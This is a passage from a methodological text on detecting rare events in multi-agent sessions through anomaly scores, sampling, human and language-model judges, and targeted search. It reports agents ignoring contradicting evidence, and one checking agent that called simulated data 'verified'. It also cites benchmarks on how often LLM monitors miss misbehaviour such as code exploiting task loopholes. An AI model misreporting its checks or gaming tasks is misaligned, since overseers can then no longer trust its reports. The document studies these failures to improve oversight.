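Engineers can also score each session by how improbable it is, or how far it lies from the others, and read the highest-scoring sessions first. This makes one-off events easier to find, because the lack of similar cases that makes them hard to cluster also raises their scores.

The score should depend on all the agents together. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021) found that, with one exception, models of several vehicles were more accurate than models of each vehicle alone. Some manoeuvres are unusual only because of where the other vehicles are. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) gives each agent its own score, based on the paths of all the agents. To rank sessions, engineers must then combine these into one score per session.

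The way prediction errors are combined makes a difference. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) analysed 28,982 five-second scenes from a Californian freeway. Each scene gives the position and speed of up to seven vehicles ten times a second. A neural network predicts the second half of the scene from the first, and large errors suggest unusual driving. The researchers summarised the errors in several ways and compared each summary with standard measures of risk. The data come from human drivers, but the method would work on any agents recorded on a common clock.

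The largest error in a scene correlated more strongly with most of these measures than the mean error did. For example, its correlation with how harshly vehicles closed in on one another was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the mean. This is probably because danger shows up as a brief spike, which averaging dilutes. But even the better correlations were modest, so unusual scenes were often not dangerous.

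The method flagged 2,832 scenes when it used the largest error as its score. At least one of two simpler detectors also flagged 86% of these. The remaining 388 included a case in which one car drifted sideways and the car behind braked abruptly, although the usual measure of time to collision never fell below its alarm threshold. Nobody knows how many of the 388 were hazardous. The number of flagged scenes also depends partly on the share of scenes to treat as unusual, which the researchers had to set in advance. They chose 15%, which would be far too high for a jam that occurs in 0.01% of episodes.

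The most thorough comparison of detectors for language-model teams is *MAADBench*. Ma and colleagues had teams solve puzzles made of small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong. They tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions and reported the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guessing).

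| What the detector learned from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| 5% of the wrong actions labelled | 0.80 |
| All training actions labelled | 0.88 |

Behaviour that nobody has seen before has no labelled examples, so only the first two rows apply to it. The best detectors without labels were language models that judged the actions. Errors in planning which puzzle to attempt next were especially hard to find, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across the detectors. These errors never stopped a team from solving the puzzle it was working on, so the result did not reveal them either. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of all failures were silent in this way.

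When one failure led to a chain of others, detectors tended to miss the first and did better on those in the middle. A reviewer who opens a session at the flagged step should therefore also read the steps before it.

If engineers can specify what the agents should do, they can look for violations instead of oddities. *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection* (2025) reports almost perfect classification of cases in which robot teams explicitly violated their mission. In the invented warehouse, a rule that flags any episode in which all four robots stand still for 20 steps would find almost every long jam, but it would not find robots circling an empty shelf. Rankings are still needed for failures that engineers don't already know about.

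Neither a ranking nor a count of flagged sessions shows how many kinds of event there are. Lyu and colleagues clustered their unusual scenes into four kinds, such as sudden braking and abrupt lane changes, but a one-off event can also go unnoticed in these clusters. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for language-model teams, used free-text labels instead. These could describe new kinds of failure, but similar cases were sometimes given different names, which makes Good–Turing estimates unreliable.

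### Ten jams among 100,000 sessions

Suppose that 100,000 invented sessions contain 10 jams, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags

0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009 sessions

Only 9 of these, or 0.9%, contain a jam. Ordinary sessions are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber the jams. In general, for event rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, the share of flagged sessions that contain the event is

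rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The detector is still very useful because, at ten minutes per session, it cuts the reading time from almost 17,000 hours to 168. But reviewers should expect about 111 ordinary sessions for every jam among the flagged sessions. If they read 50 flagged sessions chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that they will find no jams, which would not show that the detector is broken.

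| False alarm rate (invented, recall 90%) | Sessions flagged | Share with a jam |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27,006 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 47% |

The top row is realistic. In a test of *LumiMAS* on an application in which an agent had changed, recall was 90% and the false alarm rate was 27%. About 77% of the alarms were correct, which implies that roughly half of the test sessions were anomalous. In the *MAADBench* test, 19.68% of the actions were wrong, and at that rate 96% of the invented detector's alarms would be correct. A high share of correct alarms on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a high share in a search for rare events, unless events are similarly rare in the benchmark.

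The AUROC does not depend on the event rate, but it can make a detector seem more useful than it is. Among 100,000 ordinary sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would rank an average of 12,000 above each jam, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 would rank 30,000 above it. These are averages, so some jams could be near the top of the list and others near the bottom.

A second detector can shorten the list. If it had the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would reduce the 1,009 sessions to about 8 jams and 10 false alarms. Detectors that use the same measurements will probably share many errors, so the second should use different measurements.

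### Reading sessions that the detector did not flag

In practice, the engineers would know only that they had found 9 jams, not that there were 10. They could not tell from the flagged sessions how many the detector had missed. The 98,991 unflagged sessions might contain one more jam or a hundred. They might also contain a different failure that the detector cannot recognise. Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of unflagged sessions as well.

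The flagged and unflagged sessions are two strata, so the weighted estimate for stratified samples applies. Suppose reviewers read all the flagged sessions and 3,000 of the unflagged ones, and find 9 jams in the first group and one in the second. Each session in the unflagged sample represents 33 unflagged sessions, so the estimated total is 9 + 33 = 42 jams, and the detector's estimated recall is about 21% rather than 90%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed jam, but there is still strong reason to examine why the detector missed it.

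If the 3,000 sessions contain no jam, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 99 among the unflagged sessions. Even if the detector had missed ten jams, reviewers would need to read about 25,600 unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A modest sample is much more likely to reveal more frequent failures. If the robots circle an empty shelf in 1 of every 500 unflagged sessions, reviewers who read 1,500 of them have a 95% chance of seeing it.

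The sample has to come from all the unflagged sessions, because a failure that the detector cannot recognise may have an ordinary score. Sessions that scored just below the threshold can help engineers decide whether to lower it.

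## Reading sessions, by people and by language models

Once a program has sorted the sessions, somebody has to read those at the top of the list and a sample of the others. This can take a long time. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 records of language-model agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many of them as long as a novel. If half of them took six hours each, one person would need about ten years to read that half. Engineers therefore often give the reading to a language-model judge, which receives a transcript and instructions and returns a verdict.

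### What a deployed judge missed

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, with five to nine customer turns each, about situations such as large group orders, dietary restrictions and cancellations. A language-model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised its service. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate then passed or failed the conversation.

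For comparison, people read every turn and every call the agent made to its software tools. They recorded a pattern only when the same fault recurred across conversations, situations or languages. In one batch they found nine such patterns, of which the automatic checks had captured two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the second batch includes the first, so the two results are probably not independent.

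The automatic checks did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They missed most problems that a reader can see only by comparing turns. These included carts with items the customer had not ordered, orders placed without a clear confirmation, and confirmed orders that the agent failed to place. In one test, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A reader has to look back three turns to tell whether the agent confirms the right order at the right price.

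The judge had recorded many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations it wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirmations or carts. It filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice" because none of its three categories fitted. The gate used neither the notes nor the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The result of zero in 100 therefore reflects how the team connected the parts more than what a language model can detect. The notes may also have included many false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its set, but two people who read 80 of the project's conversations found defects in only 19% and 11% of them.

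The system is a single agent serving one customer at a time, not a group of learning agents. The human reference also excludes anything seen only once, so the study cannot measure recall for one-off events. Its main finding is still relevant to groups, because a joint behaviour also depends on how parts of a record relate to each other. If a judge of group sessions found only one event in five, engineers would need five times as many sessions to find a given event as they would with a judge that missed nothing.

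Engineers who know a judge's error rates can try to correct its results. If the judge flags a share a of sessions and has recall r and false alarm rate f, the estimated event rate is

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If a judge with a recall of 20% and no false alarms flags 10% of sessions, the event rate is about 50%. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives a rate of zero, whatever the true rate is.

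The correction is also unreliable for rare events. The invented detector, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, flags 1.0089% of sessions, from which the formula correctly recovers the jam rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the engineers believed the false alarm rate was 0.9%, they would get a jam rate of about 12 in 10,000. They have to read the flagged sessions to find out how many contain a jam.

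### Evidence that went unused

A reader can find a problem only if the record contains some sign of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such signs in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them teams of language-model agents answering research questions. In 68 runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 60 of these. In 41 of the 60, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

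The sample contains only failed runs, so it would often exclude runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and recovered. These figures therefore do not show how often agents ignore contradictions in general. The annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between human annotators. In the 88 runs that already had a human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed the original error within one step of that label 59% of the time. The study still gives readers a specific sign to look for, which is an agent carrying on as if it had not received a message that contradicts it.

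Language models do not always recognise misbehaviour in the text they are given to read. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 3,010 responses to judge. Half contained misbehaviour, and the other half were acceptable responses to the same requests. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

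Explicit violations of safety rules were the easiest to catch. When the models had to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer of these violations but raised many more false alarms. Quoting helped little with responses in which a misleading hint had distorted the reasoning, probably because the signs are scattered through the text.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model to detect safety violations in code, and its miss rate for them fell from 59% to zero. But the same model missed 86% of the cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task. A detector trained on known jams may therefore miss other kinds of failure. The test used single responses rather than group sessions. It also used mostly inexpensive models, so a stronger model might miss less.

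Results are better when a model only has to assign labels from a fixed list to runs that are known to have failed. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 60 such runs with 17 types of error. The measure of agreement was the F1 score, which for two readers is

F1 = 2 × (labels both assigned) / (labels of the first + labels of the second)

Agreement was 0.61 on average between the model and a person, and 0.55 between the two people. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the people matched on only about half of their labels. The test also cannot show whether the model would have noticed an error that was not on the list.

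### Choosing sessions and joining the records

People therefore still need to read some sessions, and the order in which they work affects what they find. They should first draw one set from the flagged sessions and a random set from the rest. The random set can reveal failures the detector cannot recognise. If a colleague shuffles the two sets together and hides the scores, readers will not be tempted to skim sessions they expect to be ordinary.

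*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests also reading runs that barely passed or failed, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Engineers should keep these runs separate when they estimate rates, because they are not a random sample. The paper also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more transcripts. In the invented warehouse, this would reveal a jam that lasts until the episode ends, but not one in which four robots block one another for 30 steps in the middle and then get free.

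Next, the reviewers should put all the agents' records on one timeline, because they could otherwise miss behaviour that looks normal in each separate record. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with an early user study, in which 14 people from a university analysed a simulated town of language-model agents with two systems. One replayed the simulation on a map and listed each agent's actions as text. The other, AgentLens, drew each agent's path as a line on a shared time axis and brought the lines together when agents met.

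When participants looked for unexpected behaviour in the replay, everything the agents did seemed logical to the participants, and having to switch between agents made the search harder. With AgentLens, one participant noticed that an agent had stayed in its room all day. Another noticed an agent reacting to what a neighbour was doing in the next room, as if it could see through the wall. Participants using AgentLens also answered two questions about interactions between agents faster, one in 78% less time than with the replay and the other in 53% less.

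This is only modest evidence for the shared timeline, because AgentLens also summarised events, searched the agents' memories and traced possible causes. Staying in a room is visible in one agent's record, and the participant who found the problem with the wall was viewing a single agent. In a more relevant demonstration from the same paper, one agent knew about a party although it had not talked to anyone about it. The shared display showed that it had been in the same room as two agents who were discussing the party, and so had overheard them.

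Sessions have since become much larger. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software that places agents' outputs and events such as messages from a human operator in one numbered sequence of turns. Every label links to its source in the transcript. In the paper's example, an agent trying to write a research paper delegated work to subagents 79 times. The subagents produced 89% of the 13 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), so someone who read only the main agent's record would have missed most of the activity. The sequence gives the order of outputs but not the time between them, so a reader still needs the original timestamps to study delays.

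### Notes first, then a codebook

Readers should write down whatever they cannot explain, and where it occurred, before they apply any categories. Otherwise they may force an unfamiliar event into the nearest category, as the ordering agent's judge did with "brand voice". A note such as "robot 2 waits although the way ahead is free" also keeps a detail that the word "jam" would omit.

Wang and colleagues made one of their main discoveries this way. While annotating runs of one system, they repeatedly found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of the 25 runs with such an answer, the people who had originally labelled the data set blamed an agent other than the coordinator. They had to name a responsible agent, so they could not record that the software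 was at fault.

After the first round of notes, reviewers can write a codebook, a list of categories with a rule for what belongs in each. For the invented jam, the rule might be that all four robots are in the corridor with at least 20 steps left, and none moves again before the episode ends. A codebook helps stop readers from using one word for different things, which happens easily. People find it hard to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, according to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the research organisation Transluce.

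The first version of a codebook will rarely fit every run. When Wang and colleagues tried theirs on 20 runs, they found 14 places where it did not fit, including a run whose final answer was correct although the process had failed. They also added a short decision tree for classifying errors, because annotators had disagreed about them in the trial. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category with a written explanation, so that readers and language models can record events that nobody foresaw.

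### Two readers for the same sessions

Two people should then code the same sessions separately, or at least a sample of them. This guards against one reader's blind spots and shows which definitions are unclear. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One marked defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed about 72 of the 80, or 90%, but in most of those neither had seen anything wrong. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

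κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) ≈ 0.61

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two people had marked 15 and 9 conversations at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For rare events, the simple percentage of agreement is almost useless. If two readers of the same 1,000 episodes each found one jam, but in different episodes, they would agree on 99.8% of the episodes and have a kappa of about zero.

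The overlap between readers also gives a rough estimate of what they both missed. If the two people noticed defects independently, the total number of conversations with defects would be about

15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17

The two readers marked 16 between them, so they may have missed about one. By the same reasoning, the first reader's recall was 8/9, or 89%, and the second's was 8/15, or 53%. The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because a defect that one reader finds hard to see is usually hard for the other too. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a genuine defect, so disagreements are worth discussing.

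Readers should have that discussion only after both have finished coding, so that neither influences the other. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, although its readers were language-model agents deciding which part of their own system had failed. When the agents assessed the session separately and then voted, their combined vote was more accurate than a single language-model evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test. But they tended to agree on the same part, often the wrong one, if they saw one another's assessments before voting. People who discuss a session too early may also agree on a wrong answer.

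### Returning to earlier sessions

When reviewers add a category, they need to recheck the sessions they have already coded. Otherwise the count depends on when somebody thought of the category. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 episodes first describe robots circling an empty shelf in episode 600, then find two more cases. Their rate of three in 1,000 would be too low if they had missed cases in the first 599. Rechecking also helps them avoid reporting a behaviour as a one-off when it had also happened earlier, before anyone had named it.

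A text search can sometimes do this quickly. Once Wang and colleagues knew what the content-filter crash looked like, they searched all 184 runs in the larger of their two collections. They found it in 26 of 58 runs of one system and none of 126 runs of the other. The search worked because the crash always leaves the same error message.

Other behaviour has no such signature. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed many that the models had phrased differently. Then people have to reread the earlier sessions, or give the new definition to a language model and check its results. They can limit the work by collecting new categories and going back to the earlier sessions after every hundred or so.

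### Tools for reading transcripts

Several current tools automate parts of this procedure. Transluce's *Analysis Overview* describes Docent, which uses language models to search transcripts, group similar ones and measure how common a behaviour is. It also collects labels from human experts. Britain's AI Security Institute offers Inspect Scout, which runs small programs called scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises users to check a subset of each scanner's results against correct labels, and to use several human annotators if the question is subjective.

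The usual instructions and procedures may not suit a search for rare joint events. Transluce's *Docent Agent* includes an example instruction to find failures that are "common in the dataset". Someone looking for one-off events would instead ask for the cases that fit no group. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* recommends a procedure in which a language model reads each transcript independently and a later step groups the results. If every agent has its own transcript, the model never reads two agents' records together, so engineers should join them first.

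There appears to be no published test of how many rare joint events these tools find. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate their software on a single run. They also warn that a judge can give the same answer every time, or agree with other judges, and still be wrong.

Teams can measure recall themselves by planting known events. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this with scientific papers, inserting errors and counting how many of them automatic reviewers found. A language model with a simple instruction found 45.8% of the errors in mathematical symbols, and a more elaborate system built on language models found 47.3%. These results do not carry over to agents, but a team could run the same kind of test with altered transcripts.

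### Dividing the work

Open-ended reading by people can find kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed, which is the best argument for it. But it is slow, and probably tiring when events are rare. Even a reader who looked only at flagged episodes from the invented warehouse would go through about 18 hours of ordinary ones for every jam, and their attention would likely lapse in that time. Short shifts can help, and planted events show how much a tired reader misses.

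Readers may also prefer striking stories. Four robots circling an empty shelf are easier to remember than four robots that each wait ten steps too long, even if the waiting does more harm. Reviewers should therefore report how often each behaviour occurred and in how many sessions, and someone should try to refute the interesting findings. In another batch of ordering conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check meant to refute them confirmed only 85.

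Language models can read far more sessions than people can, and they may notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human and automatic reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of the same papers. This is a reason to use both, although it does not show that all their comments were right.

A sensible division of work is for people to read a small random sample without preset categories and use it to write the codebook, and for a language model to then apply the codebook to many more sessions. In the invented example, reading 300 episodes takes 50 hours and has a 95% chance of including a given behaviour that occurs in 1 episode of 100. The sample has only a 3% chance of including the corridor jam, so it cannot replace the flagged set. But it would probably include some shorter hold-ups between robots, which people could use to write a first definition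 of a jam.

The language model should receive the joint record, with instructions to compare what the agents did and to use the label "other" for anything it cannot classify. People then read the sessions it flags and a random sample of those it passes as normal.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) divides the work differently, in studying errors made by single agents. Two language models annotate each record, and their disagreements help to decide which records three researchers examine most closely. This directs the researchers' time to difficult cases, but an event that both models miss causes no disagreement. Kim and colleagues' comparison of 71 models suggests that such shared errors are common. The researchers do not see one another's judgments while they review, but they do see the models' labels and explanations, which may influence them. Having people code a random sample before they see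 any model's labels would help with both problems.

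## Constructing the situations in which events occur

Readers and detectors can find an event only if somebody has recorded it. A random sample from the invented warehouse needs 29,956 episodes for a 95% chance of containing a corridor jam, because the four robots hardly ever meet there. If engineers start every episode with all four robots in the corridor, 1 episode in 16 ends in a jam, so they need only

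ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/16) = 46.4

or 47 episodes. This is an example of targeted search, which means choosing starting states, partners or opponents so that events occur more often than under random sampling.

Engineers can still work out how often the event happens in ordinary use. They divide episodes into two strata, those with a full corridor and all others, weight each stratum's event rate by how often that stratum occurs in ordinary use, and add the results. Suppose 1,600 invented episodes starting from a full corridor contain 100 jams. Full corridors then contribute 0.0016 × 100/1,600 = 0.0001, which is the true rate because the invented jam needs all four robots and other episodes contribute nothing. In a real warehouse, three robots might also jam, and episodes starting from a full corridor would never reveal those jams. If three robots jammed once in every 1,000 of their meetings,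 the overall rate would rise by 0.0256 × 0.001, or about a quarter.

The engineers have to estimate the frequency of the situation, 0.0016, from ordinary episodes. Ten thousand of them contain about 16 full corridors, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 25%. Combined with the 10% error from the constructed episodes, this gives the product an error of about 27%. Counting jams in 11,600 ordinary episodes instead would give an error of more than 90%.

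### Constructed states that differ from natural ones

The calculation is also accurate only if the constructed corridors resemble those that arise naturally. Suppose each robot is equally likely to be heading north or south, and jams happen only when two are heading each way. Six of the 16 possible combinations have two heading each way, so the jam rate in those meetings must be 1 in 6 to give 1 in 16 across all combinations. An engineer who always places two robots at each end will measure 1 in 6 and estimate an overall rate of 2.7 in 10,000, nearly three times the true rate. An engineer who always sends all four robots north will never see a jam.

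It is safer to save the complete state whenever four robots meet in a corridor during an ordinary episode, and to start new episodes from those states. Running each of 16 saved states 100 times gives 1,600 episodes, but they cover only 16 situations. If jams happened only when one robot had a low battery, and this was true in a tenth of these meetings, there would be a 19% chance that none of the 16 states included a robot with a low battery.

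The saved state has to include the agents' memory. Many learned policies keep an internal memory of earlier steps, and a robot placed in the corridor with an empty memory may not act like one that has just seen another robot enter. For language-model agents, the state includes their transcripts, unread messages and shared files.

### Tests written by hand

People often know which situations are awkward before any agent has failed in them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) studied agents that play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook onion soup and deliver it for points. They first tried pairing the agents with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. They instead adapted the unit test from software engineering, in which a programmer writes down an unusual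 input and the correct output.

The tests cover ten kinds of situation. Five concern unusual states, in which the right action is the same whoever the partner is. For example, the agent starts with the wrong object in its hands and has to put it down. Three concern partners. In one, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding and the agent is in the way, so the agent has to move. The last two require memory. In these, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent should take over its work. The agent can recognise what kind of partner it has only from earlier steps, because a single observation of a motionless partner doesn't show whether it has paused or stopped playing.

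The researchers first listed awkward situations and turned each into a concrete case with one obviously correct response. They discarded situations in which several responses would have been reasonable. Next they trained some agents, watched them play, and joined in, deliberately behaving in ways uncommon for people. The problems they noticed gave them ideas for further tests. They also made several versions of each test, with players and objects in slightly different places, because a learned agent can pass one version and fail another.

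No trained agent scored above 65%. Low scores could mean that the tests were unreasonable, so Knott and colleagues also ran a hand-designed planning program. It scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. The program has almost no memory, so an agent can probably pass many of the memory tests just by planning sensibly.

The tests showed a benefit of varied starting states that average reward did not show. Agents that began training games from states that had occurred in games between people, rather than from the standard starting position, scored higher in nearly every test category. But their average reward with 20 partners they had not trained with fell if their training partners were planning programs, and stayed about the same if their training partners imitated recorded human play.

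Neither the average reward nor the test score predicts performance in use, because the average reward depends on which 20 partners the researchers chose and the test score isn't weighted by how often each situation arises. Better test scores may be well worth a small loss in everyday reward if a failure can injure someone, but they may not be if the agents seldom meet the unusual states and can recover easily.

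In the hypothetical warehouse, a state test could place a dropped pallet in the corridor, and a partner test could add a robot that never reverses. A memory test could make one robot break down, so that the others have to notice it isn't moving and find another route. Such tests are easy to repeat after every retraining. However, they cover only situations that somebody thought of, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust.

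### Predicting which starts will fail

A program can also learn where failures are likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind on single agents, but the method would work on groups if the starting conditions described all the agents. One agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and had to keep it on its feet. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell in only 1 episode of 110,000, so its own record contained too few falls to learn from.

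The researchers therefore trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were much more common. The network estimates f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x, taking into account how far training had progressed. To search for a failure, their program draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the agent fails. Drawing a starting condition and making a prediction take much less computation than simulating an episode.

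To estimate the failure rate as well, they used importance sampling. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of a start and Q(x) is the probability with which the program chooses it, the estimate from n episodes is

p_estimated = (1/n) × Σ [P(x_t) / Q(x_t)] × c_t

where c_t is 1 if episode t fails and 0 otherwise, and P(x_t) / Q(x_t) is the episode's weight, as in stratified sampling. The estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The square root means that a start which fails 100 times as often as another needs only ten times as many extra runs.

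Suppose that the invented episodes begin at the busiest moment, and that a predictor gives a failure probability of 0.0625 for full corridors and a cautious 0.0001 for all other starts. The program accepts each randomly drawn start with probability √f(x), which is 0.25 for a full corridor and 0.01 otherwise. It rejects about 99% of starts, but it has not yet simulated any of them. Full corridors then make up 3.9% of the episodes it runs instead of 0.16%, and about 1 in 415 episodes ends in a jam. Each jam has a weight of 0.0016/0.0385, or about 0.042, so the estimated rate is

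0.0024 × 0.042 = 0.0001

The caution is worthwhile even though a predictor that gave zero for all other starts would produce a jam in every sixteenth episode. If Q(x) is zero for a start that can fail, the program never tries that start, and its estimate will be too low however many episodes it runs. As long as every start that can fail has some chance of selection, an inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but still correct on average.

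| Task | Goal | Episodes with random starts | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | Estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |

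For the humanoid, finding a failure took about 6 minutes of simulation instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The gain for estimating the failure rate was much smaller, about 34-fold, because a search needs only one failure while an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. The researchers also compared 50 humanoid agents from different points in training. With random starts, 36 never failed and so could not be ranked against each other. With the predictor, the researchers could choose an agent more than three times as reliable.

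### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method depends on earlier agents failing in the same kinds of situation as the final one. Uesato and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. Early agents provide many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but this changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the estimated rate, because a constant factor cancels out.

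In these two tasks the assumption held reasonably well. The researchers checked their estimates against random episodes, about 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the predictor had overlooked a large class of failures, its estimates would usually have been too low. But the agents' weaknesses had partly changed by the end of training. A simpler search, which reran the starts that had caused falls during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes to make the final humanoid agents fall. For one of the five agents, none of these starts caused a fall.

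The assumption is more doubtful for groups of learning agents, because they can develop new ways to fail as they improve. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, early seekers never surfed on boxes, so a predictor trained on their records could not have learned where box surfing would happen. Similarly, warehouse robots might mostly crash into each other early in training, but later jam in a corridor because each waits for the others. A predictor trained on the crashes would then direct the search towards fast-moving robots and away from the corridor.

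Engineers can test the assumption by training the predictor on the first half of the training record and checking how it ranks the failures in the second half. They should also keep some random starts by running a random search alongside the predictor, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. At worst, the combination needs twice as many episodes as random search alone.

### Searching for many different failures

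A search that always picks the most likely failure can keep finding the same one. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for many different failures in TiZero, a team of agents that play simulated football. TiZero was trained for 45 days and beat earlier learned teams by a wide margin. The search method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which TiZero does badly but another team could do better.

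The measure for this is regret. For a starting position θ,

regret(θ) = V_θ(π*, π_T) − V_θ(π_T, π_T)

where π_T is TiZero, π* is the best possible team, and V_θ(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B. A result is 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps (a full match has 3,000). A low average alone would not show a mistake, since some positions are lost whoever plays them. Those positions have low regret because even the best team would lose.

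The best possible team is unknown, so the researchers replaced it with 51 reference policies, made up of the game's three built-in bots and 48 copies of TiZero saved during its training. No reference policy can do better than the best possible team, so regret calculated with a reference policy is a lower bound on the true regret. If a reference policy always scores against TiZero from some position, and TiZero playing itself from there never scores or concedes, TiZero's regret at that position is at least 1.

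The program divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball starts. With 51 reference policies, this makes an archive of 8,160 cells, each of which can hold one starting position. After filling some cells with random positions, the program repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored position and its reference policy.
2. Move the ball and the 20 outfield players slightly at random.
3. Play the new position four times with the reference policy and four times with TiZero in its place, both against TiZero, and calculate the regret.
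4. Store the new position in the cell for its ball location if that cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret.

Small improvements accumulate, and the archive keeps failures from all over the pitch instead of many copies of the worst one.

In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the weaker team scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. Watching these positions revealed several faults. TiZero passed to team-mates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players also shot from narrow angles and kept the ball when a team-mate was better placed to score. They always sprinted, and in one case three defenders failed to stop an opponent who was running slowly with the ball.

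The researchers compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies in random positions. The second kept the same archive as MADRID but filled it with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, so most of MADRID's later gains came from altering positions that were already bad for TiZero.

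Each average uses only four games, and the archive keeps the highest values, so some high regrets may be luck. In a hypothetical position where two equally good teams each score in a quarter of games, regret would still come out at 1 or more in 3.8% of attempts. After 100 attempts, a cell would almost certainly contain such a value. Engineers should therefore replay stored positions with new random seeds before counting them as failures. Luck cannot explain MADRID's lead over the second search, because that search also kept its highest values.

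If every reference policy makes the same mistake as TiZero, the calculated regret is zero. This is a real possibility because 48 of the 51 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero. Regret also misses behaviour that does not change the score. The pursuers that Grupen studied, in which one member made most of the captures, would have no regret if a fairer division of work earned the same reward. A high regret also does not show how often the position arises, since the search started from randomly placed players.

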